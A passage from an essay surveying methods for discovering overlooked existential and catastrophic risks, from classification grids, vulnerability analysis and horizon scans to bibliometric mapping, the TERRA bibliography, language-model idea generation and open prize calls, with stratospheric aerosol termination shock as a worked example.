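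Guillaume gives the example of planners who want to store water from wet years for use in a drought. They can build a dam or store the water underground, where less of it evaporates. Suppose they choose underground storage because it looks $10 million better. They want to avoid discovering later that the dam would have been better value. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each 1% rise in the cost of the underground works reduces the advantage by $0.5 million, and each 1% fall in crop prices reduces it by $1 million. Costs would have to rise by 20%, or prices fall by 10%, before the dam became the better choice. But a 10% rise in costs together with a 5% fall in prices would also be enough, so planners who checked each variable separately would overestimate how safe their choice was.

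Planners can do this calculation, and monitor costs afterwards, without knowing why costs might rise. The causes can stay in what Guillaume calls a "black box". Planners can partly open the box, for example by signing a fixed-price contract, but they should then allow for the chance that the contractor won't finish the job. Similarly, the ozone instrument at Halley Bay could detect a fall in ozone without anyone knowing what might cause it.

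Guillaume concedes that the technique assumes it is easier to start with objectives. That assumption is often reasonable for existential risk. People's needs for food, water, air and a tolerable temperature hardly change over the centuries, whereas new inventions add to the things that could deprive people of them. A person in 1850 could not have put nuclear war on a list of hazards, but could easily have written that most of humanity would starve if harvests failed everywhere for several years. A plan for feeding people through such a period would also have been useful after a nuclear war.

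The list of essential systems can still have gaps. The same person would have left out the electricity grid, because nobody depended on one yet. Outcomes can be as unexpected as causes. A reader of Guillaume's article mentioned a project in which patients with HIV fed their medicine to their animals, which the organisers had not thought of as something to avoid. Guillaume replied that they could have started from a broader objective, that patients take their medicine, and allowed for it to fail for unknown reasons. This is a fair answer, but a broader objective, though less likely to leave something out, is also less useful for deciding what to watch, and one as broad as "humanity survives" is almost useless.

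Watching for trouble and adapting also takes time. Ozone depletion took years, so governments could respond. A physics experiment that destroyed the planet would leave no time to adapt, so the cause of a very fast hazard has to be known in advance. It is also harder to say which system must not fail if the outcome to avoid is a permanent dictatorship, because people living under one might have plenty of food and electricity.

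### Classifying the ways a catastrophe could happen

In *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) turn the outcome-first approach into a grid. They include any catastrophe that could kill a large part of humanity, so their subject is slightly wider than existential risk. They define a critical system as one whose disturbance beyond some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. They ask three questions about any scenario.

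| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Which critical system fails? | Physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole-organism, ecological or sociotechnological |
| How does the failure spread round the world? | Through natural processes on a global scale, through networks that people have built, or by copying itself |
| At what level does prevention fail? | Individual, interpersonal, institutional or beyond institutions |

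If people lack the technology to deflect an asteroid, its impact could raise dust that spreads round the world and blocks the sunlight crops need. A volcanic super-eruption or a nuclear war could destroy harvests in the same way. Avin and colleagues conclude that ways of producing food without much sunlight may deserve more attention than someone studying each hazard separately would give them.

Investigators can also use the grid to search for hazards by asking whether anything could fit each combination. Even these coarse headings give 7 × 3 × 4 = 84 combinations. For instance, Avin and colleagues mention a virus that infects several species of fish and travels on ocean currents, which combines an ecological system with something that copies itself and a natural means of spread. They hope that exploring neglected combinations will reveal unknown unknowns, but acknowledge that even a complete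 search would not rule out surprises.

Avin and colleagues tested only part of their grid, by placing eight familiar scenarios in a table of systems and means of spread. They left out failures of prevention because these divide each scenario too finely. For example, a pandemic that starts because a government neglected to monitor animal diseases poses a different policy problem from one that starts with a laboratory escape. The omission is unfortunate because the least obvious variables may be among the failures of prevention. In their example of the Fukushima nuclear accident, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it. An engineer who studied only reactors and tsunamis would have had no reason to look for this conflict of interest.

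The grid is also circular, because Avin and colleagues based its categories on existing academic fields so that it could double as a directory of experts. It is therefore good for finding gaps between fields but poor for finding a field that nobody has thought of. An empty space in the grid also doesn't show that anyone has missed something, since there may be nothing dangerous that belongs there.

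### Looking for weaknesses instead of hazards

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, think that the field concentrates too much on hazards. They borrow a formula from the study of disasters:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, and exposure is the contact between that weakness and the hazard. An earthquake, for example, threatens a town only if the buildings can't withstand the shaking (vulnerability) and stand in an earthquake zone (exposure). Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula is only rough, but it shows why weaknesses are worth looking for. If several hazards would do their damage through the same weakness, halving that weakness halves the risk from all of them, including any that nobody has listed.

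Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise.

| Type | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | From the kind of creatures we are | People need food, water and air almost continuously |
| Passive | Nobody has taken a precaution | Little public investment in food that could be produced during a volcanic winter |
| Active | People have acted without enough care | The world depends on a few staple crops, which farmers grow as monocultures |
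| Intentional | Somebody keeps the weakness on purpose | Nuclear forces stand ready to launch on a warning that could be false |

Liu and colleagues subdivide the passive and active types of weakness into those in what people have built, in their institutions and in their culture. This reveals some mundane candidates, such as a flaw in a computer chip that nearly everyone uses, or public distrust of the authorities during an epidemic. They call the slow collapses that might result "boring apocalypses". Someone looking for a single dramatic event would probably overlook them.

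Intentional vulnerabilities are especially hard to search for. Liu and colleagues give the example of an intelligence service that finds a flaw in important software and keeps it secret to attack a rival later. The flaw is an unknown unknown for everyone else, and even diligent reading will not uncover it, because the people who know about it have a reason to hide it.

The search for weaknesses also depends partly on knowing the hazards. Researchers can notice that nobody has invested in food for a volcanic winter only if they already know about volcanic winters. Passive vulnerabilities are mostly missing defences against listed hazards. Active vulnerabilities are more promising, because researchers can see that the world relies on very few crops without having a particular crop disease in mind. Liu and colleagues themselves exempt hazards so large that no amount of resilience would help,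 such as a physics experiment that made the Earth uninhabitable.

### Combining familiar things

Many surprises come from interactions between two things that people already understood separately. The economist Rick Szostak compares them to the unexpected interactions between drugs that doctors in different specialities have prescribed to the same patient. Szostak argues in *Can examining cross-disciplinary interactions illuminate unknown unknowns?* that academic disciplines produce ignorance of such interactions, because each one studies how its own subjects affect one another and pays much less attention to outside influences. Economists, for example, have elaborate theories of how markets settle into equilibrium, but changes in the weather or in political institutions can upset it.

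Tyson Browning similarly thinks, in an article for i2Insights, that many and perhaps most so-called unknown unknowns in engineering and business projects could have been known in advance. After disasters such as the loss of a space shuttle, investigators often find that someone on the project knew the crucial fact but it never reached the people in charge. In other cases, familiar components interacted in ways no one had foreseen. The ozone hole and nuclear winter are fairly good examples of hazards that could have been known in advance.

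Szostak goes further and claims that major historical transformations always involve interactions across disciplines, citing flowcharts of dozens of transformations, including the development of agriculture and the growth of state bureaucracies over the last century. The flowcharts support this claim less than they seem to, because any change big enough to count as a major transformation will affect the economy, politics and the environment, so several disciplines are bound to study it. They also leave out interactions between disciplines that did not lead to a major transformation.

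The possible combinations are also numerous. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, started from a catalogue of 302 hazards, which form 45,451 pairs and more than 4.5 million groups of three. A reader who asked Szostak how to choose between possible links suggested that things usually interact most strongly with others at the same level of organisation, so that ripples in gravity, for instance, can't explain anything about the economy. Szostak replied that choosing would take "collective triage" and wondered whether there could be a guideline or whether people would have to judge case by case. The reader's rule may be good on average, but it would have been a poor guide to the ozone hole, where reactions on tiny cloud particles affected the atmosphere over a continent.

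### Searching the blank spaces in a table

Sinclair-Desgagné proposes a more orderly way to look for combinations using formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that organises data about objects and their attributes. The investigator draws a table, marks which attributes each object is known to have, and then studies the blanks. Somebody in 1980 might have drawn this table, with a question mark for each blank.

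| | Destroys cities | Spreads radioactive fallout | Cools the climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | × | × | ? |
| Large volcanic eruption | × | ? | × |
| Reactor accident | ? | × | ? |

In this kind of analysis, a "concept" is a group of objects and all the attributes they share, provided that no other object in the table has all of those attributes. Nuclear war and large eruptions form a concept with "destroys cities". The question marks make up a negative table, which has its own concepts. One consists of nuclear war and reactor accidents, which both lack a mark under "cools the climate". Sinclair-Desgagné calls this an anti-concept and advises investigators to examine its parts. One part is nuclear war paired with cooling, which Crutzen and Birks made plausible in 1982. A part that turns out to be a real connection is called a "seed" because it can lead to further discoveries. Someone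 who had checked all four question marks in 1980 would have asked about nuclear winter two years earlier, along with three questions that produced little.

The central theorem is that every seed lies inside an anti-concept. Let *G* be the set of objects, *M* the set of attributes and *R* the set of pairs that investigators already know to go together. The blanks are (*G* × *M*) ∖ *R*. If *R*⁺ is the set of pairs they know about after a discovery, the new pairs are *R*⁺ ∖ *R*, and any new pair that involves only the old objects and attributes must have been a blank. The theorem is close to true by definition, since a connection can't be new if it was already in the table, though Sinclair-Desgagné finds it somewhat surprising. The practical benefit is that investigators have to write down every combination, including ones that look silly.

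A seed exists only if the discovery includes at least one new link between things already in the table. If the discovery consists entirely of a new object, such as a mirror cell that nobody has thought of, the blanks contain no trace of it. The results also depend heavily on the choice of columns. Nuclear winter is easy to find in the table above because there is a column for cooling the climate, which people planning for nuclear war in 1960 would probably not have included.

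Sinclair-Desgagné says it remains to be seen whether the procedure is useful in practice, and that listing all the concepts in a table is generally burdensome. In the worst case, a table with 30 rows and 30 columns contains 2³⁰ concepts, more than a billion. But the table has only 900 cells, so an investigator willing to give up the mathematics can go through the blank ones one at a time.

### Asking people in a horizon scan

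Investigators who search alone will choose rows, columns and essential systems from what they already know. Bammer (2022), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on unknown unknowns*, therefore recommends including more diverse perspectives, and quotes Michael Smithson's advice to consult people with different backgrounds from one's own. A horizon scan is a structured way to do this. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, one of an annual series, defines the method as a systematic search for "potentially significant medium- to long-term threats and opportunities" that a field does not yet recognise well.

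Scans vary, but one that uses a group of experts typically goes like this:

1. The organisers set the scope, including how far ahead to look and what counts as unfamiliar. *Scanning horizons in research, policy and practice* recommends clear guidelines at this stage, as for any major project.
2. They recruit participants, who each submit a few issues.
3. The participants score all the issues privately.
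4. They see how the group scored, discuss the issues and score them again. This is the "Delphi" method, which lets people change their minds without having to follow the most senior person in the room.
5. The organisers publish a short list.

It is probably best to collect the submissions before showing anyone the existing list, because people in the fault-tree experiments paid too little attention to causes they weren't shown.

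Some scans rely on documents instead of people, and these tend to reproduce whatever has already received attention. *What could go wrong?*, an essay that compares lists of catastrophes, cites a 2020 finding by Boyd and Wilson that nuclear war accounted for 69% of the explicit mentions of existential risk in the United Nations' digital library, while supervolcanoes and synthetic biology hardly appeared or were absent. The scientific literature is also biased. According to *Aligning Horizon Scanning Approaches with Differing Needs and Topics*, researchers favour subjects that are easy to fund and publish, and these are often the concerns of richer countries. A scan can correct for this only if its participants don't all depend on the same funders and journals.

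### The 2024 scan of catastrophic risks

Dal Prá and colleagues applied the method to global catastrophic risk in 2024. Thirty-two scientists submitted 96 issues that they thought were going unnoticed, and the group narrowed these to the 15 that a majority considered most important. *What could go wrong?*, written by one of the 32, describes all 15. They include the destruction of a major trading hub, satellite collisions that fill low orbits with debris, a decline in the ocean's ability to absorb carbon dioxide, and governments with too much debt and too little public trust to cope with a disaster.

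Hardly any of these would have been new to a specialist, but the way they combine is less familiar. At least six of the 15 join two subjects that researchers often study separately, such as artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons, or environmental damage and political extremism. This is roughly what Szostak would predict. It could also result from the method, because an issue must make sense to a majority of the group to reach the final list, and a combination of two familiar subjects makes sense to more people than something strange.

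Majority voting is a serious drawback in a search for unknown unknowns. A hazard that only one participant understands may be the most valuable proposal, yet it is among the most likely to be voted down. The Good–Turing estimate also relies on items that come up only once. Organisers who want to find missing hazards should therefore publish the rejected proposals too, of which there were 81 in this case.

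Making the list longer does not reliably solve the problem either. In 2024, Tähtinen and colleagues compiled 153 possible crises from 1,714 documents and interviews with 54 experts, and the essay calls this the most extensive catalogue of its kind. UNDRR started with almost twice as many hazards and picked out ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe. Yet UNDRR needed a separate section in its report for "missing and underrepresented drivers", where it discusses two, climate change and artificial intelligence. Both were already among the world's most widely discussed dangers. They are hard to fit into a catalogue of hazards because they change how likely or severe other hazards are, which makes them variables as much as hazards.

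### How earlier scans turned out

Evidence on whether scans work is limited. The 2014 conservation scan describes the series as influential, but a scan can influence people without being right. A better test is to check what an old scan left out. *Trouble on the horizon* does this briefly for research on biological invasions, the spread of species to places where they do harm. In an earlier scan, Ricciardi and colleagues did not anticipate that a global pandemic or the rise of artificial intelligence would become challenges for the field. They did identify military conflict as an issue, although not in Europe.

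Epidemiologists had been warning about a pandemic for years, so its omission shows that one field can overlook a danger that is prominent in another. *Trouble on the horizon* says that scans of this subject have often been unsurprising because they start from current evidence and trends. It suggests asking each participant for at least one "wild card", a highly improbable event. That seems an easy and sensible addition. But its examples of events that few people expected include the fall of the Berlin Wall and the 2008 financial crisis, which are much easier to recognise as wild cards in hindsight.

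One scan's omissions aren't enough to calculate a success rate. Someone would have to take many old scans, count how many of their issues became important, and compare the results with those of people who made lists without any special method. *Aligning Horizon Scanning Approaches* argues, however, that scans are not necessarily meant to predict the future, and may be worthwhile if they help decision-makers consider something in time. This is true, but it is rather hard for a scan to fail by that standard.

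### Asking language models

A language model is trained on text from far more disciplines than any panel of experts covers, so it might find connections that no single participant would. Ye and Liu (2025), in *U2F*, tested a similar idea in software engineering with a system of three cooperating agents. One looks for hidden assumptions in a problem, another searches for overlooked approaches, and the third turns the results into a plan. The searching agent borrows ideas from unrelated fields, reasons backwards from the goal and checks its suggestions against outside sources. These are versions of the methods that Szostak and Guillaume recommend to people.

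In an illustrative case, a user asks for a better night camera because the pictures from a factory are blurry. The model suggests that the real problem may be too little light. It adds that brighter lighting would also deter criminals, which the user had not considered.

Ye and Liu ran the system on 218 real software tasks and asked 15 experts to judge the results. The experts' novelty scores were 14% higher, while their feasibility scores stayed at about 4 out of 5. A separate measure of how far the proposals differed in meaning rose by 51%. A language model also judged the results, and its scores were consistent with these findings.

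This is encouraging but only loosely relevant to hazards, because the system was looking for solutions, which engineers can try out, and nobody can safely try out a catastrophe. Ye and Liu also count something as an unknown unknown if it is absent from a project's documents and takes deliberate exploration to find. This describes one team's ignorance, which a model can often fix because someone else has written the answer down. The experiment doesn't show how a model would handle a hazard that nobody has described, or whether it would adopt its user's blind spots when the user supplies the list. A fairer test would give a model an incomplete list of hazards and only text from before the missing hazard became public, then check whether the model identified it and how many false alarms it raised.

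### An example: stratospheric aerosol injection

Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, as large eruptions do. A researcher who starts with causes would probably study how the particles affect sunlight, rainfall and ozone. One who starts with essential systems would ask how the spraying could lead to a worldwide failure of harvests, and could then identify stopping the spraying as one way this might happen.

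Once spraying stops, the particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, but the carbon dioxide stays in the air, so the warming that the particles had offset returns quickly. Researchers call this termination shock. Avin and colleagues include it among their eight scenarios, and Liu and colleagues class such a project as an active vulnerability because people would have created the weakness themselves. Participants in the 2024 scan also chose it, fearing that a disaster or an international conflict might disable the spraying and cause several degrees of warming in a short time.

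To see why the speed matters, suppose the particles hide 2 °C of warming that would otherwise have built up over 80 years, and that all of it returns within ten years of the last flight. Farmers would then face warming eight times as fast as they would have without any spraying. Working backwards from the harvests brings up several variables:

- How much warming the particles are hiding. This grows for as long as emissions continue to build up, so a programme that is fairly safe to stop after five years may be disastrous to stop after fifty.
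- How long the interruption lasts. A gap of a few months might hardly matter, because many of the particles would still be in the air.
- How many countries could restart the spraying independently, and whether others would let them.
- Whether the event that stops the spraying also damages farming or trade.
- How much food is in storage, and how quickly farmers could change their crops.

Most of these concern politics, logistics and agriculture, and none is a property of the particles, so a team of only atmospheric scientists could easily give them too little attention.

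Combining the proposal with other known hazards raises further questions. A nuclear war could end the spraying and fill the sky with smoke. Survivors might face severe cold until the smoke cleared, then rapid warming with no working programme to prevent it. Assessing either hazard alone would leave out this sequence. The ozone hole suggests another combination, since anyone planning to add particles to the stratosphere has reason to ask what reactions will take place on them.

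Guillaume's crossover calculation can also help here. Suppose that a century of spraying would prevent 10 units of harm, and that a termination shock would cause 100. Spraying is the better choice only if the chance of a long interruption during the century is below 10%, or about 1 in 950 each year. If the shock could be an existential catastrophe, the acceptable chance would be far lower. Investigators don't need to know whether the interruption would come from war, bankruptcy, sabotage or something that nobody has thought of. They could compare the limit with how often large international programmes have broken down for any reason, since that record would include breakdowns that nobody foresaw. Very few such programmes have lasted long enough to test whether they could meet a limit of 1 in 950 a year.

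## Finding the relevant disciplines

Investigators who have listed what matters when stratospheric spraying stops can see that they need an agronomist and someone who knows about international agreements. Finding help with an unlisted variable is much harder, because nothing indicates whom to ask. A reasonable first step is to find out who already studies existential risk, which makes it easier to notice who is missing.

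### Who takes part now

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, mapped the field using OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly publications. In July 2024 they downloaded all 3,437 documents they found there that mentioned "existential risk" or the wider term "global catastrophic risk".

They grouped these documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same sources. A shared source counts for more if few other documents cite it, because the two documents then probably deal with the same subject. If 100 documents in the collection cite a famous book, it adds only 1/100 to the link between any two of them. If only two documents cite an obscure report on volcanic ash, it adds 1/2 to their link. Software then sorted the documents into clusters, and the researchers removed clusters on unrelated matters,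 such as the threat an illness poses to one patient.

Ten clusters remained: the field's foundations, artificial intelligence, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism (the use of technology to overcome human limitations), food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnology. The review covers 1,105 documents. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed about 60% of the publications. About 75% of the authors were men, as were all ten of the most prolific, many of whom worked at a few specialised institutes.

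The gaps are more surprising. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, although people have studied it for as long as they have studied human-made climate change. Research on asteroids is missing, and there is very little on ecosystem collapse. Jehn and colleagues found no document that explicitly examined conflict between great powers as a global catastrophic risk. Artificial intelligence, by contrast, usually accounts for about a quarter of each year's publications.

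However, these are gaps among documents that use particular terms. Research on nuclear war began decades before either term became common, and scientists who simulate nuclear winter can publish in climate journals without using either. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge this and list relevant work that their search could not find, including studies of how long Earth-like planets stay habitable and research at the University of Helsinki on shocks to the world's food supply. Their search even missed a paper by Jehn and others on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war, because it mentions neither term. A missing cluster may therefore mean that nobody is doing the research, or only that the people doing it have no contact with the field.

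Bibliographic coupling introduced another bias. About half of the documents shared too few references with the rest to join the main group, so Jehn and colleagues set them aside and looked through them by hand. Some had faulty reference lists, but others were important, such as Milan Ćirković's chapter on observation selection. Investigators who want expertise from distant fields should probably start with the documents set aside this way.

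They could also use coupling without the keyword search. Starting from a paper on nuclear winter, they could search the whole catalogue for anything that cites the same sources, whatever its authors call their subject. This would be a good way to find neighbours such as the Helsinki group. It probably wouldn't have led ozone researchers in 1974 to the people who observed polar clouds, because the two groups had little reason to cite the same papers.

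### How TERRA finds papers

The Existential Risk Research Assessment, or TERRA, is a bibliography run by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Its organisers describe TERRA on its website as a "recommendation engine". Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2020), in *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, explain how it works:

1. The organisers search Scopus, a database made up mainly of journal articles, for phrases such as "human extinction", "doomsday" and "end of the world".
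2. Volunteers read the titles and abstracts in random order and label each publication relevant or irrelevant.
3. A neural network trains on 80% of the labelled abstracts. It turns each of the first 200 words into a set of numbers that reflects how the word relates to others, and uses these to predict the volunteers' labels. The organisers test it on the remaining 20%.
4. The search runs again every month. The network estimates how likely each new publication is to be relevant, and the volunteers receive an email listing the promising ones. A publication enters the main bibliography only after somebody has checked it.

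By the end of August 2018, 51 volunteers had assessed 10,001 publications, and 2,313 of these had at least one vote for relevance. The volunteers often disagreed. Of the 5,961 publications that at least two people had assessed, 1,722 had at least one vote for relevance, but only 628 had two or more.

Users can choose how cautious the network should be. Recall is the share of the relevant publications that it finds, and precision is the share of its recommendations that turn out to be relevant. Higher recall means lower precision, so people have more to read. Shackelford and colleagues give these estimates for 2,758 publications that nobody had yet assessed:

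| Setting | Recall | Precision | Abstracts to read | Relevant publications among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 | 122 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 | 233 |
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 | 305 |

Going from low to medium recall means reading about four more abstracts for each additional relevant publication, and going from medium to high means about eight. Finding the last 4% of relevant publications would mean reading the other 1,500 abstracts, or more than 100 for each relevant one. Most readers would sensibly stop before then, but someone looking for an overlooked discipline has less reason to, because the network is more likely to reject a paper from an unfamiliar field.

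### Whether past judgements can reveal a new field

The 96% figure also covers only publications that the keyword search found and that volunteers would call relevant.

The instructions to volunteers exclude work that is only "implicitly relevant". Volunteers should accept a paper on the probability of an asteroid impact that kills everyone, but reject one on the geological evidence of a past impact. The rule is sensible for a bibliography, which would otherwise have to include much of geology, but it would also have excluded a 1980 study of Antarctic clouds or a 2020 study of how immune cells recognise molecules. A network trained on labels made under this rule will learn to reject the kind of paper that could have revealed the ozone hole or the danger of mirror life.

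So a model trained on past judgements is unlikely to find a truly unfamiliar field. It can find unfamiliar authors who write about familiar subjects, and it might pick out a paper from a neighbouring field that describes a worldwide crop failure in slightly different words, because the network gives related words similar numbers. TERRA's volunteers may be better at widening the search. Shackelford and colleagues say that many of them were previously unknown to the Cambridge centre, which was able to recruit them to its network.

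The volunteers' disagreements could also help identify missing disciplines. For 1,094 publications (1,722 − 628), exactly one volunteer judged the work relevant and at least one other did not. Many of these lone votes were probably mistakes, but some may have come from people whose training let them see a connection that others missed. The bibliography ranks publications by votes for relevance minus votes against, so these appear fairly low. An investigator could start with them and ask each lone voter to explain their choice.

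Agreement also depended on the subject. Among publications with at least one vote for relevance, average agreement was 56%. It was 74% for biotechnology, but for ecosystem failure, geological disasters, and war and terrorism it did not differ significantly from the average. Shackelford and colleagues warn against marginalising the less distinctive risks, though they note that the more distinctive ones might be bigger. War and ecosystems are also among the gaps that Jehn and colleagues found later. The two findings aren't fully independent, because both teams searched for similar phrases and Luke Kemp belonged to both.

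The summary in the 2024 reprint of *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning* advises using tools like TERRA alongside bibliographies that people compile by hand. Today's language models could also read a paper on any subject and suggest how its findings might affect, say, the world's harvests, instead of predicting the volunteers' labels. This would avoid copying past judgements of relevance, but somebody would still have to decide which papers to give the model and which harms to ask about.

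### Publishing the problem

Investigators who can't name the discipline they need can publish the problem and let experts come to them. The British Parliament did this in 1714, when it offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way to find a ship's longitude. Isaac Newton, who advised the board that judged the entries, insisted that only astronomical methods could work. The practical solution was a clock built by John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker.

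*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studies a modern version run by InnoCentive, a company that publishes scientific problems for other firms. For each problem, the firm and InnoCentive's staff write a two- or three-page statement of the problem, the prize, the deadline and the criteria for success. Anybody can register and read a summary, but they must accept terms on confidentiality and intellectual property before they can read the full statement. Entrants don't know who else is working on the problem, and the firm judges anonymous entries.

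The data cover 166 problems from 26 firms in ten countries. The firms' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them, in some cases after several years of work. InnoCentive announced the problems to as many as 80,000 registered people, of whom 14,659 opened at least one full problem statement and 993 submitted a solution. The firms declared 49 problems solved, or about 30%, and gave prizes to 59 people.

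Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the people who had submitted solutions and asked how far each problem lay from their own field. The researchers first modelled who submitted a solution and then who won, because people who enter a contest may differ from those who only read about it. The further a problem was from a person's expertise, the more likely that person was to win. Women also did significantly better than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute this to many talented women being excluded from the centre of their professions, which left them with fresh approaches and more reason to enter.

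The proposed explanation is that a problem can be hard in one representation and easy in another. In ordinary *x* and *y* coordinates, a circle of radius 5 around the origin is *x*² + *y*² = 25. In polar coordinates, which describe each point by its distance *r* from the origin and its angle, the same circle is *r* = 5. A rectangle is simple in *x* and *y* but awkward in polar coordinates. Somebody trained in only one system will find some shapes needlessly difficult. Similarly, a physicist solved one firm's stubborn chemical engineering problem by treating it as a problem in electromagnetism.

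These results don't show that outsiders are generally better than specialists. The firms' specialists had already solved the problems that their usual methods could solve, so the problems that reached InnoCentive were unusually suited to people with different methods. The winners also judged their own distance from the problem after they knew they had won, and they may have overstated it because they enjoyed remembering the win as unlikely. An open call works because it reaches many outsiders, since any one of them will probably fail and needs useful knowledge to succeed.

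### Outsiders and surprising research

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, looked for a similar pattern in science as a whole, using 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. For each year they modelled which combinations of subjects researchers would be expected to publish on, and treated a paper as surprising if its combination was unlikely under the model.

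The model assigns each keyword *i* a probability θ*ᵢd* of belonging to each of several hidden fields *d*, and a number *rᵢ* for its popularity. The expected number of papers that combine a set of keywords *h* is

λ*ₕ* = (Σ*d* Π*ᵢ* θ*ᵢd*) × Π*ᵢ* *rᵢ*

where the products run over the keywords in *h*. The part in brackets is the chance that all the keywords belong to the same field. Suppose there are two fields, and keywords A and B each have a 90% chance of belonging to the first and a 10% chance of belonging to the second. For A and B together, the bracket is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If keyword C has the opposite probabilities, the bracket for A and C is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A paper that combines A with C is therefore less than a quarter as likely as one that combines A with B, if B and C are equally popular. Shi and Evans did the same with the journals that each paper cites,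 to measure how unusual its mixture of disciplines was.

They then compared surprise with success, counting a paper as a hit if it was among the 10% most cited from its year. Biomedical papers that were most surprising in both keywords and cited journals were about five times as likely as average to be hits.

Shi and Evans's most useful comparison for deciding whom to invite is among three possible sources of surprising work: scientists with unusual careers, teams whose members have different backgrounds, and "expeditions", in which researchers publish in a journal far from their own field. Expeditions were the best predictor of a hit. The most surprising ones were 3.5 times as likely as a random biomedical paper to become hits, and the association was even stronger in physics. For patents it was not statistically significant, perhaps because inventors cross between fields so often that doing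 so no longer sets anyone apart.

Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper on CFCs was an expedition in this sense. The finding suggests that giving one committee seat to a specialist from a distant field may not be enough. Investigators might do better to let people from another field take over part of the problem and then present their answer to the specialists who usually study it.

Some of the evidence on distance is unfavourable. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* cites an earlier study in which interdisciplinary programmes in Dutch physics had less impact than programmes at the core of the subject, although the difference shrank when the researchers used relative measures of impact. *Adapting to LLMs* (2025) describes evidence that very large changes of subject can reduce a researcher's impact, perhaps because outsiders have trouble getting recognition. Shi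 and Evans could study only attempts to cross fields that ended in publication. If most attempts fail, a biologist who turns to physics may still have poor prospects, even though the few who publish do very well. Shi and Evans also do not claim that crossing fields causes success.

### How far this applies to catastrophes

Open calls need a way to recognise a good answer, even when the best approach is uncertain. Parliament specified how accurate a method of finding longitude had to be, and InnoCentive's clients could test a proposed solution in a laboratory. Jeppesen and Lakhani consider clear criteria essential when an organisation asks outsiders to solve a problem.

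A prize for the worst danger to humanity that nobody has thought of would attract many entries, but there would be no good way to judge them. Only about 6% of the people who submitted solutions to InnoCentive won anything, and the firms that posted the problems had experts and tests to identify the winners. Judges of unknown dangers would have to rely on what seemed plausible to them, which depends on the disciplines they already know. Citation counts would not help much, because a warning can attract a lot of attention and still be wrong.

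An open call is more promising when investigators have found a gap but do not know who could fill it. After 1974, ozone researchers could have issued a call asking how chlorine compounds react on cold particles, a gap that Molina and Rowland had already named. The researchers issuing the call would not have needed to know that surface chemists could answer the question, and others could have checked the answer in a laboratory.

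A call can also invite people to look for mistakes in an existing argument. Once Tegmark and Bostrom had described the mistake in the safety case for the Brookhaven collider, others could check it. Entries for a prize for finding such mistakes could therefore be judged by a reasonably clear standard. Mistakes are also easier to look for than unknown hazards, because the argument is already written down.

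The wording matters because people respond only if they see that they have something to offer. Immunologists might have ignored a call about the dangers of mirror life, which they thought of as science fiction. They could more easily have answered a question about how the immune system would detect a bacterium whose proteins were mirror images of the usual ones, because they wouldn't have had to believe that anybody would build it. But to ask that question, someone must already have realised that the immune system matters. Before that, the organisers could only have asked what normally stops bacteria from spreading and hoped that an immunologist replied.

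The need for secrecy is another difficulty, because a detailed account of how a pathogen might evade every defence could help somebody who wanted to make one. Organisers could copy InnoCentive and publish only a summary, giving the details to people who accept conditions. But if they also vet people by qualifications, they may exclude the unexpected contributors who make an open call worthwhile.

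### The charge that the field is too narrow

If the people who study existential risk share a narrow view of it, they may not notice that they need anyone else. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that this has happened. They criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which they say combines the beliefs that a future with highly advanced technology could contain enormous value, that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that people therefore have an overwhelming duty to prevent that failure. On some definitions in this tradition, a peaceful and fair society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe.

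One of Cremer and Kemp's complaints is that, in the most influential work, researchers examine a few hazards separately and ask whether each could kill everyone. Specialists in disasters and climate change also study vulnerability, exposure, the risks created by people's responses, and how failures spread from one system to another. In Cremer and Kemp's example of volcanoes, a researcher looking for a single eruption that could end civilisation will study the largest ones, but a smaller eruption could also be catastrophic if it damaged infrastructure that the world depends on. Only a researcher who considers smaller eruptions will see a need for experts on ports, power grids or communications.

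Cremer and Kemp admit that alternatives exist, including the frameworks of Avin and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues, but say that few people use them. In May 2021, Liu and colleagues' paper had 24 citations, while two founding papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom had 1,046 between them. The comparison is a little unfair, as Cremer and Kemp partly acknowledge, because Bostrom's papers were published years earlier.

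They also object to the field's narrow membership. They say it is based largely in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that analytic moral philosophers dominate its highest levels. They want the field to include people with different professions, nationalities, incomes and values, and want citizens' assemblies to consider its policy recommendations. In support they cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, whose models show that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones.

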